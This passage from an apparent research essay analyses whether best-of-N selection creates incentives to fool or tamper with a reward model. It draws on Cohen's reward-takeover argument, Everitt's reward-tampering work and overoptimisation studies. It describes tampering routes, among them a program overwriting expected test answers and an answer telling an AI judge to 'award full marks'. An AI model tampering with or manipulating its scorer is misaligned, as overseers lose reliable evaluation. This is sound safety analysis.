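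A defender of the whole-system view can reply that the list is fixed only for a given round. Raising N makes it longer, and a long enough list may include very strange outputs. If scoring one of them were enough to alter the scorer, the selector might return it for its inflated score, without any forecast of that effect. But this reply assumes that a candidate can affect the scorer, which doesn't follow from the system maximising a score. Maximising a score does favour answers that fool the scorer, since such an answer only has to be on the list and score highest.

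### Whether it matters who aimed at the harm

Some people would say this analysis misses what is important. Dangerous medical advice is just as bad for a patient who follows it if best-of-N selected it and nobody intended it. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought the practical question was whether developers need to make their reward functions much more secure, because optimisation amplifies problems as well as solutions. Developers who use best-of-N have a reason to do so whether or not anything in the system has an incentive to influence the scorer.

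The source of the harm still affects what developers should do about it. When a commenter on Turner's 2025 essay asked how plans should differ for an AI that "truly" optimises reward, one reply was that protecting the reward function would matter more, and the traditional problem of giving the AI the intended goal would matter less. With best-of-N, developers can often remove the cause. In the earlier example with 1,000 samples, returning the first answer instead of the highest-scoring one would almost always avoid the error that fools the scorer. Using a scorer that detects the error would also keep it from being selected. Neither change would be as reliable against a generator that was itself trying to fool its graders, because it would try even when only one answer was sampled, and it might look for a weakness in the new scorer.

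## The view that an incentive needs a causal path from output to scorer

A best-of-N system can gain by influencing its scorer only if an output can change the scorer in time to affect a score the selector compares. That depends on where the outputs go and when scoring happens. Arguments that advanced agents will seize their reward depend on similar details, although those arguments are about more capable systems.

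### Why an advanced agent might take over its reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent that learns its goal from reward can never separate the reward signal from the thing the signal should report. In the paper's example, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is the number in the camera image. Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions affect that number.

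Two explanations fit everything the agent has experienced so far. Its reward might equal the number on the box, or it might equal the number the camera sees. The agent can test this by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, which rules out the box. From then on, the agent's best plan is to control what the camera sees and keep anyone from interfering. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a short version for general readers, adds that the agent could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids or meddling humans, so it would compete with people for all the energy on Earth.

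The argument needs six assumptions, which Michael Cohen restates in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. They describe a reinforcement learner that plans far ahead. The right-hand column below applies them to best-of-N sampling with a fixed scorer, an application that is not part of Cohen's argument.

| What Cohen assumes about the agent | Does best-of-N meet it? |
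|---|---|
| 1. It forms hypotheses about how its surroundings work, including where reward comes from, at least as well as a person | No. The generator may be able to write such hypotheses, but it receives no scores to explain, and the selector forms none |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and knows when information is worth its cost | No. The selector only compares numbers |
| 3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the intended explanation of reward | The question doesn't arise, because the selector uses the recorded score whatever it means |
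| 4. It can test the rival explanations cheaply | No. The round ends with the choice, and no result comes back |
| 5. Its range of actions is rich enough that taking control is probably possible | This depends on what the outputs can reach |
| 6. It can beat less capable opponents, such as people trying to stop it | This depends on the generator |

Cohen thinks the third assumption fails for a chess program, because "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler explanation than one about a computer on Earth that records wins. A chess program would therefore never test the second explanation. A selector is biased the other way. If someone overwrote a stored score, it would choose by the overwritten number, with no experiment required to establish that the number is what counts. Best-of-N therefore relies on the recorded number from the start, as Cohen's agent eventually does, but it can't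 make plans to alter that number.

Cohen describes two ways for the fourth assumption to fail, and both resemble best-of-N. The first is a short horizon. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, he explains that an experiment isn't worthwhile if it takes up a large part of the time the agent cares about. A selector considers only the current round, which is about as short as a horizon can be. But Cohen warns that an agent that maximises its reward until a clock runs out might find a way to break the clock.

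The second way is for the agent to stop seeing its reward. It then can't run the test with the paper, because it wouldn't see the result. Cohen thinks it would keep giving some weight to each explanation and pursue a weighted average of the two goals. A generator in best-of-N doesn't see its scores either. If training had left it pursuing reward, the lack of feedback would remove its reason to experiment, but it might still care about the scorer.

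Cohen rejects Turner's view that trained systems mostly don't pursue reward. He imagines an agent that is repeatedly given unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it must treat the score as evidence of what it should do, which Cohen considers the same as deliberately optimising reward. Even if he is right, his example depends on the agent seeing the score while it plays. A generator with fixed weights that receives no scores can't learn this way.

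Cohen is also less worried about systems that stay close to imitating people. In his view, a language model trained only to predict human text has no incentive to gain power. Adding reward while holding the model close to that imitation resembles quantilization, which chooses at random from the best few per cent of the options a trusted source might produce. Best-of-N is similar, because it can return only what the generator was likely enough to write. Cohen's concern about quantilization therefore also applies to best-of-N. When the imitator is uncertain about what a person would write, it gives some probability to many different texts, and strong selection can pick an extreme one.

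### Causal influence diagrams

Most of Cohen's assumptions concern the agent's abilities. Another approach leaves those open and asks what the agent's decisions can affect. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use causal influence diagrams for this. A diagram contains three kinds of node:

- A square is a decision that the agent makes.
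- A diamond is a quantity that the agent tries to maximise, such as reward.
- A circle is anything else that can vary.

A solid arrow from one node to another means the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

Suppose a courier earns more for arriving early and has to choose a route. The diagram has these arrows:

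- route → arrival time → pay
- route → scenery
- weather → arrival time

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause something if it can cause it and doing so increases the agent's reward. This closely matches the causal meaning of "incentive" used here. In a diagram, a node can pass the test only if it lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. Arrival time lies on such a path, but scenery doesn't, because it has no effect on pay, and neither does the weather, because the choice of route can't change it.

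The weather was a problem for an earlier definition. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) compared what an agent could achieve by its ordinary decisions with what it could achieve if it also controlled some other node, X. The agent had an incentive to intervene on X if:

best expected reward when the agent also sets X > best expected reward when it doesn't

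By this definition, the courier has an incentive to intervene on the weather. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) objected that the definition includes events the agent can't feasibly bring about, and so overstates what shapes its behaviour. The same mistake is easy to make about scorers. Almost any best-of-N system would return higher scores if its scorer gave everything full marks, but this creates no incentive if no output can make the scorer do that. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives the general rule that an agent can't cause an outcome, intentionally or otherwise, if no path leads to it from the agent's decision.

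These diagrams can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. Ruling out an incentive also requires a complete diagram. *Agent Incentives* (2021) shows that if a node affects what the agent maximises but the diagram omits the arrow between them, a real incentive is missing from the analysis.

### Changing the reward function or changing what it sees

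Everitt and colleagues divide the machinery that produces reward into two parts. The first is the reward function, usually a computer program that turns information into a number. The second is the equipment that supplies the information, such as a camera. An agent can interfere with either part.

*Reward-function tampering* means improperly changing the reward function's program or the feedback that trains it. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves, so a capable agent could in principle rewrite its own score. The researchers also built a small grid world in which an agent should bring diamonds, not rocks, to a goal area. Two squares control how many points the reward function gives for each. The agent gets the most reward by walking over these squares until rocks and diamonds both earn a point, then collecting everything.

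*Reward-function input tampering* means feeding the reward function false information without changing its program. In one hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug that makes its GPS receiver show it at the destination, so it stops driving. In another version of the grid world, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, as if taping little pictures to a camera lens. The reward function still runs as written, but it counts the fake diamonds as real.

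Both count as tampering with the scorer in the sense used here. The earlier dispute over an AI that overwrote its timer was in effect about which kind of tampering the overwriting was.

Everitt and colleagues separate tampering from cases where the reward function gives too much reward for some outcome and the agent pursues it. In output selection, the corresponding case is fooling the scorer. An essay containing the sentence "award this answer full marks" is also an example, if a language model does the scoring and obeys the sentence. The essay exploits a weakness in the scorer without changing the scorer's weights or instructions.

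### Judging plans by the current reward function

One remedy for reward-function tampering is to change how the agent evaluates its plans. Suppose it is deciding at time 1. Let S₂ and S₃ stand for the state of the world at the next two steps, and let Θ₁, Θ₂ and Θ₃ stand for the reward function in force at each time. A standard agent adds up the rewards it expects to receive:

R(S₂; Θ₂) + R(S₃; Θ₃)

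This gives it a reason to change Θ₂ and Θ₃. Under *current-reward-function optimisation*, the agent judges every future state by the function in force now:

R(S₂; Θ₁) + R(S₃; Θ₁)

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested this in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, using a grid world where the agent could push around the words that stated its reward rule. Suppose the room holds three rocks and one diamond, and the current rule gives one point per diamond. A standard agent can push the words so that rocks count instead, then collect three points. An agent that scores plans by the current rule gives that plan zero because it delivers no diamonds, so it fetches the diamond. In the experiment, the standard agent quickly learned to tamper. The other agent didn't, and it did much better at collecting diamonds, although its recorded reward was lower.

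The agent would still do better if the current rule were more generous. But that rule was in place before the agent acted, so there is no causal path from the agent's decision to the rule.

An agent that expects to follow a different rule later may still try to protect its current rule, for instance by avoiding a user who wants to correct it. Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that plans as if the current rule would govern all its later choices. Such an agent has no reason to protect the rule or to change it, but only under certain conditions. One is that the rule affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the rule, for example, changing it might persuade them to cooperate.

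The remedy does not address false inputs, since a fake diamond also earns a point under the current rule. Everitt and colleagues suggest addressing these by basing reward on the agent's full history of actions and observations, or on its beliefs about the world. Cohen is sceptical of the whole approach. He calls reward-function tampering a "phantom" problem for agents that plan with a model of the world, because an agent that already knows its reward function doesn't need to model how that function might change. He considers input tampering the serious problem, and argues that the proposed solution requires a perfect hand-built model of the world, which nobody can produce.

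### Text that a scorer reads before release

Everitt and colleagues analysed agents that learn during deployment, and observed that tampering becomes possible when an agent acts in the same environment that computes its reward. They didn't draw diagrams of best-of-N, so the next three diagrams apply their rules to output selection. Each treats the generator and selector as one decision-maker that chooses an output to maximise the score the selector compares.

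In the first diagram, a fixed reward model reads a text before anyone else does:

- text → score
- reward model → score
- text → what the user does after release

The text can affect its score, so the system can gain from text that the reward model scores too highly. But the causal diagram has no arrow from the text to the reward model or from the user's later actions to the score, so the system has no incentive to alter the reward model.

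Suppose two candidates answer a question about setting up a server. Candidate A is correct and scores 0.82. Candidate B scores 0.79 and includes a command that would make the reward model give every output 1.00 if an employee of the AI company ran it. The selector returns A because it has the higher score. An employee could run B's command only after B was released, which would be too late to affect the comparison.

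Cohen once proposed a safer agent that relies on the same order of events. The agent and a human operator share a sealed room, the agent's only actions are messages to the operator, and all its reward arrives before the door opens. The agent has no incentive to affect the outside world, because those effects would come too late to earn reward. Cohen admits that it might still manipulate the operator into rewarding false statements. Unlike a person, whose judgement can change during a conversation, a reward model with fixed weights is not changed by the text it scores.

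This result depends on there being no arrow from the text to the reward model, and a developer could be wrong about that. If the reward model reads all the candidates together, one candidate might lower the scores of the others. A rare string of characters might trigger a bug in the scoring software, and a larger N makes it more likely that some candidate contains such a string. Everitt and colleagues expect that a sufficiently capable agent would find ways around most attempts to isolate its reward function. Cohen's fifth assumption is that a capable enough agent with enough options can probably do something if nobody can give a theoretical reason why it is impossible. An ordinary generator that writes text for a well-isolated reward model has far less capability and far fewer options than that, but its safety still depends on the engineering that isolates the reward model.

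### Programs that run before the scoring

If the candidates are programs, a system often has to run them before it can score them. When a program runs on the same machine as the scorer, its output can reach the score in three ways:

- program → test results → score
- program → scorer's code or expected answers → score
- program → forged test results → score

Only the first route is intended. The second is reward-function tampering and the third is input tampering. Both take effect before the selector compares the scores, so tampering can help an output get chosen in that same selection.

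Suppose three programs attempt a task with ten tests. Each runs on its own fresh machine, alongside a copy of the scorer.

| Program | What happens when it runs | Score from the scorer after the run | Score from a clean copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It passes seven tests | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | It passes nine tests | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | It passes two tests, then replaces the expected answers with its own | 1.0 | 0.2 |

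The selector returns C, the worst of the three, when it uses the scorer on each machine, and B when it uses a clean copy of the scorer. The clean copy plays much the same role as the current reward function in Everitt and colleagues' remedy, because it scores what the program did by the rule in force beforehand. Like that remedy, it doesn't protect the scorer's input. If C forged the record of its test results, a clean scorer that relied on the record would still give it 1.0. The developer must therefore also collect the results somewhere the program can't reach.

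Running all the candidates on one machine can make the problem worse. If C runs first, the scorer compares A's and B's answers with C's, most of which are wrong, and marks correct answers wrong wherever C's differ. But selection favours tampering that raises a program's score above its rivals' scores. If C made the scorer give full marks to everything, it would only tie with the programs that ran afterwards.

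### Answers that change tomorrow's scorer

A developer may retrain its reward model every night on users' ratings of the day's answers. An answer released today can then affect the scorer used tomorrow, even if today's scorer was perfectly isolated:

- today's answer → today's score
- today's answer → users' ratings → tomorrow's scorer → tomorrow's scores

The second path reaches the scorer but doesn't affect today's score, and the selector compares only today's scores. Suppose answer A scores 0.90 today and leaves the scorer unchanged, so tomorrow's answer will also score 0.90. Answer B scores 0.85 today but would lead users to give ratings that change the scorer, so tomorrow's answer would score 1.00.

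| Answer | Score today | Score tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| B | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.85 |

An ordinary selector returns A. An agent that maximised the two-day total would choose B and would have an incentive to influence the scorer. Both could face identical candidates and consequences. They would differ only in whether tomorrow's score counts in today's choice.

A developer could unintentionally make influence on later ratings count in selection. Suppose the scorer predicts the total ratings a user will give over the next month. An answer that would make the user rate everything more generously might deserve a higher score, and a sufficiently accurate scorer would give it one. The selector would still compare only current scores, but those scores would include the value of influencing later ratings.

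Answers can also distort later versions of the scorer even when nothing has an incentive to distort it. If the reward model slightly overrates long answers, users will mostly see and rate long ones. Retraining on those ratings might strengthen the preference or correct it, depending on how users rate the long answers. The risk is greater in loops that return scores to the generator, because each round then directly affects the next.

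### Who makes the decision?

The three diagrams represent the whole system as a decision-maker that chooses an output to get a high score, though neither part does this on its own. If the selector alone is the decision-maker, it has no incentive to influence the scorer, even with program C, because the tampering has already happened when it chooses.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) warns that researchers often assume a causal model without much justification, and that a wrong model can lead to mistakes about safety. It defines agents roughly as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. This definition suggests a test that doesn't depend on choosing a decision-maker in advance.

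Suppose the file of expected answers was read-only until yesterday, so program C could not replace it. Today the file is writable, and the system returns C instead of B, so it responds to the new way of influencing the scorer. Suppose instead that the developer starts retraining its reward model on users' ratings tonight. Today's answers stay the same, because the new path doesn't change any score that the selector compares. By this test, the system behaves like an agent towards a scorer that its programs can alter as they run, but not towards the scorer that tonight's retraining will produce.

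An incentive may matter even if nothing can foresee the benefit of acting on it, though a critic could dispute this. Everitt and colleagues say that the incentives in their diagrams matter mainly for systems capable enough to exploit them, but they decline to assume that this takes advanced causal reasoning, since "competence often precedes comprehension". Best-of-N is a good example, because a system that runs all its candidates and keeps the one with the best result doesn't need to predict which ones will tamper successfully.

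The tampering can be accidental. Suppose an occasional program contains a careless clean-up command that deletes the failing tests, and the scorer gives full marks when no test fails. Like the rare error in the earlier example with 1,000 samples, such a program is more likely to turn up as N grows, and the selector will prefer it to any program that leaves the tests intact and fails one. This can happen without the generator or the selector predicting the effect. Program searches have also exploited their evaluators in practice.

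Foresight matters much more when the effect comes after the selection. An ordinary selector neither favours nor penalises an answer for changing a future scorer. A generator that already had the goal of influencing future scorers could therefore write answers that score well now and also shift later ratings, and the selector would return them because of their current scores. The incentive would then come from the generator's own goals, which the three diagrams leave out.

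## How hard best-of-N selection pushes on a learned reward model

Best-of-N can favour answers that the scorer wrongly rates highly, even when nothing in the system is trying to fool it. How much this matters depends on how far selection can move the delivered answers away from what the generator would have written without it. Simple probability limits that shift, whatever the scorer rewards. This partly settles whether to expect answers close to the generator's usual output, as someone thinking only of the generator might, or the strangest high-scoring text that exists, as someone who sees the whole system as a score maximiser might.

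### The amplification limit

Let p be the probability that one run of the generator produces a certain answer. A best-of-N system can deliver that answer only if it is among the N candidates. The chance of this is no more than the sum of the chances for the separate draws, so:

chance that the system delivers the answer ≤ p + p + … + p = N × p

The same holds for a whole class of answers, such as all answers containing a particular error. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses this limit to work out how much harm an inaccurate reward model can do. If the generator never writes an answer, p is zero and best-of-N can't select it, however large N is.

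Only an answer with a very high score gets close to the limit. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 contains an exploit, meaning a feature that makes the scorer rank it above everything else. As in the earlier example with 1,000 samples, the chance that the system delivers an exploit is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 1 in 10,000, this is about 0.16 per cent for N = 16 and 63 per cent for N = 10,000. Selection makes middling answers rarer instead. If half of the generator's answers score higher than a given answer, best-of-16 delivers that answer only when the other 15 candidates all score lower, so users see it about 2,000 times less often than the generator writes it.

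The limit separates best-of-N from a planner that could work out what would fool the scorer and then write it. Such a planner might return a text that the generator would produce once in a trillion attempts, while a system that picks the best of 10,000 samples would return it at most once in 100 million requests. The limit gives less protection against more common exploits. If the generator produces an exploit once in 10,000 attempts, a service that answers a million requests a day would return about 100 exploits a day without selection and about 1,600 with best-of-16.

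### Divergence from the generator

To describe the shift in a system's answers as a whole, researchers usually use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each answer that the system delivers, divide the probability that the system gives it by the probability that the generator gives it, and take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over the delivered answers. It is zero if the system and the generator behave identically, and for best-of-N it has a simple formula:

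divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N

The derivation takes three steps:

1. Give each answer a rank u, the share of the generator's answers that score lower. In a single draw, every rank between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
2. The best of N draws has a rank of u or less only if all N draws do, which has probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density N·u^(N−1), and this is also the factor by which selection changes the probability of an answer with rank u. At the very top, where u = 1, the factor is N, which is the amplification limit again.
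3. Averaged over the winners, the logarithm of that factor is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. For the best of N draws, the average of log u is −1/N, and the formula follows.

The formula is exact if no two answers tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proved that it is an upper bound otherwise. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. It grows slowly with N, from 1.84 nats for best-of-16 to 8.21 for best-of-10,000.

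The formula does not depend on how good the scorer is. A scorer that ranked answers for meaningless reasons would shift the outputs just as far as an excellent one, but the shift would not improve them.

The benefit of selection is also limited. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study a simple model in which answer quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that a method with divergence K can't raise average quality by more than σ√(2K), however much it knows about the answers. This limit is about 1.9σ for best-of-16 and 4.1σ for best-of-10,000. Going from 16 to 10,000 candidates therefore roughly doubles the maximum gain, while the chance of delivering the 1-in-10,000 exploit rises about 400-fold.

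### Why the winning score is too high

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-N to an auction. The highest bid usually comes from someone who overestimated the item's value, so the winner tends to overpay, which economists call the winner's curse. Best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest reward model score, so it similarly tends to pick one that the reward model overrated.

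Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case. Suppose that each score is the answer's true quality plus an unrelated random error, and that both follow bell curves with an average of zero. Then:

expected quality of an answer with score s = s × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If quality and error vary equally, on average half of a high score is error, so a winner that scores 2.5 has an expected quality of 1.25.

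This explains why selected outputs tend to be worse than their scores suggest, but not why quality would ever fall as N grows. In the formula, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so a larger N always helps a little. Quality falls only if the errors follow a different pattern among the very highest scores. This can happen, for example, if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a bell curve.

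The exploit described earlier has this effect. In the table below, quality and error still follow bell curves with equal spread for ordinary answers, but one answer in 10,000 gets the top score despite having only average quality. The last column gives quality in standard deviations above the generator's average.

| Candidates (N) | Divergence in nats | Chance of delivering an exploit | Average true quality |
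|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.16% | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.0% | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 9.5% | 2.07 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 63% | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 10.51 | almost 100% | about 0 |

The winning score rises with each row. True quality peaks at around 1,000 candidates, then falls sharply as exploits displace good answers. Without the exploit, true quality would have reached 2.72 at N = 10,000.

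Real reward models probably don't have a single flaw like this. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline they measured to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training examples, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores far beyond the point where length helps. Strong selection picks out the answers for which that rule no longer holds.

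Best-of-N selection does damage only through the scorer's errors. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-N. But it also shows that in reinforcement learning, a perfectly accurate reward model can train a generator less well than a less accurate one.

### Measured rises and falls

Having people judge the true quality of thousands of answers is expensive, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a large "gold" reward model with six billion parameters (weights) in place of human judges. The gold model labelled which answer was better in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then used a small model to select answers and the gold model to check the selected answers.

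The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the divergence, this curve fitted the results for best-of-N:

gold score = d × (α − βd)

The numbers α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α is how quickly selection helps at the start, and β is how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that benefit. The researchers guessed this formula from runs with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results with up to 60,000.

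Under this formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times as large. If the peak comes at 2 nats, or about 19 candidates, all the benefit is gone by 8 nats, or about 8,100 candidates. A developer who doubles or triples the best N loses little, but one who assumes that more computation can only help may generate thousands of candidates and do no better than with a single answer.

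Larger reward models had smaller values of β, and more training data also helped. A larger generator made little difference. With generators of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between the two scores was almost the same. This would be expected if the decline came from selection and not from the generator's skill at exploiting the reward model, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

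Khalaf and colleagues repeated the design with a generator of 1.4 billion parameters and much smaller reward models, scoring 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs they mislabeled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement between human judges. They define the *hacking threshold* as the setting beyond which true quality falls while the score and the divergence keep rising. Not every scorer has such a threshold, since quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall first and then recover.

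They also present a theorem that the curve turns at most once, however true quality varies with the score, but that claim is too strong. Suppose an answer of rank u, as defined before, has quality u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰. Average quality under best-of-N is then about 0.55 at N = 4, 0.45 at N = 25 and 0.58 at N = 100, so the curve turns twice. The theorem holds if quality turns at most once as the score rises, which may well be true of most reward models.

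A gold model is also a reward model, so these experiments can't detect mistakes that it shares with the smaller models. Mathematics problems avoid this because their answers are either right or wrong. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, drew up to 512 answers per problem from a small Llama model and chose among them with OASST, an openly available reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent by N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent.

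In one of their examples, the reward model scored 1,000 answers to a problem about laundry. The highest-scoring answer was long and carefully laid out in numbered steps, but it calculated half of the wrong person's laundry and arrived at 50 pounds instead of 100.

The result depends heavily on the reward model. Huang and colleagues ran best-of-8,192 on GSM8K with one generator, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, and four reward models. Accuracy was 5.6 per cent below that of a single answer with the smallest reward model, OASST, and 13.1 per cent above it with the largest, ARMO-RM. The number of samples at which over-optimisation sets in therefore varies with the reward model, and selection with a good enough one can still improve accuracy at thousands of samples.

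Aouad and colleagues looked at how much of this depends on the amount of training data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the best N up to 8,192. The gain at that N grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, a 500-fold increase in data, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, would raise it by only about 40 per cent. The fit is good, but for the smallest reward model a plain log M fits almost as well, so the square root is less certain than the general finding that returns diminish sharply.

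Their theory also suggests how N should grow with M, the number of human comparisons. The divergence that a reward model can usefully support lies between log √M and log M, apart from a constant. Since the divergence of best-of-N is about log N, the useful number of candidates should grow at a rate between √M and M. A developer who wants to draw 100 times as many candidates should therefore expect to need at least 100 times as many human comparisons.

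### Pushing less hard

The most direct remedy is to choose N well. HedgeTune, a procedure from Khalaf and colleagues, uses a sample of answers with both a reward-model score and a true score to find the N at which further candidates stop helping. It requires the true scores only once, for calibration, and they might come from a slower, more accurate judge. If the prompts later change, the best N may change too.

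Other remedies keep a large N but limit how strongly the selector favours the top candidate. *Soft best-of-N* picks a candidate at random, weighting each by e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 every candidate has the same chance, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. If scores run from 0 to 1, one candidate's weight can be at most e^λ times another's, so no answer can become more than e^λ times as likely as it was under the generator. With λ = 2, that factor is about 7.4, even with a million candidates.

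In one of Khalaf and colleagues' artificial tests, the reward model was wrong only on the top 5 per cent of answers. With about 50 or more candidates, a well-chosen λ still gave about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) found that the softer rule helps most when the reward model is poor.

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler method, which draws N candidates and returns a random one from the top N/M, where the developer chooses M. No answer can become much more than M times as likely as it was without selection, however large N is. With M = 16 and N = 10,000, the system picks at random from the top 625. An exploit that appears once among the 10,000 candidates has a 1 in 625 chance of being returned, or 0.16 per cent, the same risk as with best-of-16. The method is nearly the same as quantilization,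 which Cohen compared with AI systems that stay close to imitating people.

Huang and colleagues' method, InferenceTimePessimism, also separates the number of samples from the strength of selection. It gives weight only to answers that score above a threshold, in proportion to how far above it they score. A setting called β controls how far the resulting probabilities can move from the generator's. On GSM8K with OASST, the method turned the 5.6 per cent loss into a gain of 0.9 per cent. With ARMO-RM, a much better reward model, it gained 12.4 per cent, against 13.1 for ordinary best-of-N, a difference well within the margin of error.

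Every such cap also makes rare correct answers less likely to be selected. The correct answer to the competition problem, 601, appeared in one of 200 attempts. If that is its true rate and the scorer ranks it first, best-of-200 will return it about 63 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent under Sriraman and Block's rule with M = 16. The cap treats a rare correct answer and a rare exploit the same way, and only a better scorer can distinguish them.

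Yu and colleagues try to improve the score itself with a method they call *caution*. They train a small network to reproduce part of the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so the size of its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The selector subtracts a multiple of this error from the score, which moved the laundry answer from first place to 996th.

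| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Familiarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Each cell gives the peak accuracy and then the accuracy at N = 512. The researchers trained the small network only on GSM8K, so the other two tests show how well caution carries over to new kinds of problem. On both, choosing the most familiar-looking answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. This result reflects the reward model's poor performance on those problems as much as the effect of caution.

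Part of the gain may also come from formatting, since caution favours answers that follow the usual format and the laundry answer lacked the required final line. Caution would not penalise an exploit that looked completely ordinary.

### Is best-of-N a bad method?

Theorists disagree about whether developers need any of these remedies. Huang and colleagues put a ceiling on how far best-of-N can fall short of a good comparison system. Without the constants and a logarithm, it is:

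shortfall ≤ C/N + ε√N

Here ε is the reward model's typical error on the generator's answers. C measures *coverage* and is large when the generator rarely writes the kind of answer that the comparison system gives. If C = 10, ε = 0.01 and quality is measured from 0 to 1, the ceiling is about 1.03 at N = 10, 0.2 at N = 100 and 1.0 at N = 10,000. Adding samples at first makes it easier to find a good answer, but later makes it easier to find one that the reward model scores wrongly. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no choice of N makes best-of-N as good as their method.

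Sriraman and Block reply that average reward is often the wrong thing to measure. Developers usually train and test reward models on comparisons, so a more natural measure is the *win rate*, the chance that the delivered answer is better than an ordinary one. They prove that, by this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method based on sampling and scoring, up to a logarithmic factor. It still gets worse when N is too large. Their bound includes N times the rate at which the reward model misjudges pairs of typical answers, a term that comes from the amplification limit. Block also worked on the paper they are answering, and the disagreement is mainly about what to measure.

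The choice of measure matters for safety because a win rate counts a slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous one as one loss each. The worst cases for average reward involve rare answers that the reward model scores very inaccurately, and Sriraman and Block explain that such answers hardly affect the win rate. Win rate is therefore a reasonable measure for a writing assistant, but much less so for a system where one exploit in 10,000 could do serious harm. For such a system, the older, more pessimistic result seems the better guide.

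### A field test on chatbot users

Almost all of this evidence comes from benchmarks. An exception is *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), which describes a test by Chai Research, a company that runs chatbots for casual conversation. The company trained a reward model on automatically collected signals from users' behaviour, and used it to reject low-scoring replies before users saw them. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, conversations became up to 70 per cent longer. For a chatbot based on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, the share of users who came back rose by more than 30 per cent.

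So selecting among a chatbot's replies can noticeably change what people do. This is plausible because, under the amplification limit, choosing among only four replies could make a given type of reply up to four times as common, and a long conversation contains many such choices.

The test doesn't show over-optimisation, at least by the company's own standard, because the reward model predicted engagement and engagement went up. But conversation length and retention don't measure whether users were better off. A reply that makes someone feel guilty about leaving might increase both. If the true goal is the user's benefit, a scorer can predict engagement accurately and still select the wrong replies.

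Irvine and colleagues also hoped to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn on the latest conversations. The chatbot's answers could then affect later versions of the reward model, as they would with nightly retraining.

### Where the limit gives less protection

All the declines measured above are cases of fooling the scorer, because the reward models take only text as input. The results are almost no evidence of how often a system would tamper with a scorer it could access.

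Gao and colleagues didn't expect their curves to apply to a generator that actively manipulates the reward model. They thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this, and they warned that the curves might break down for stronger ones. The later experiments don't settle whether the curves hold for stronger models, since none of them used a generator with more than about seven billion parameters.

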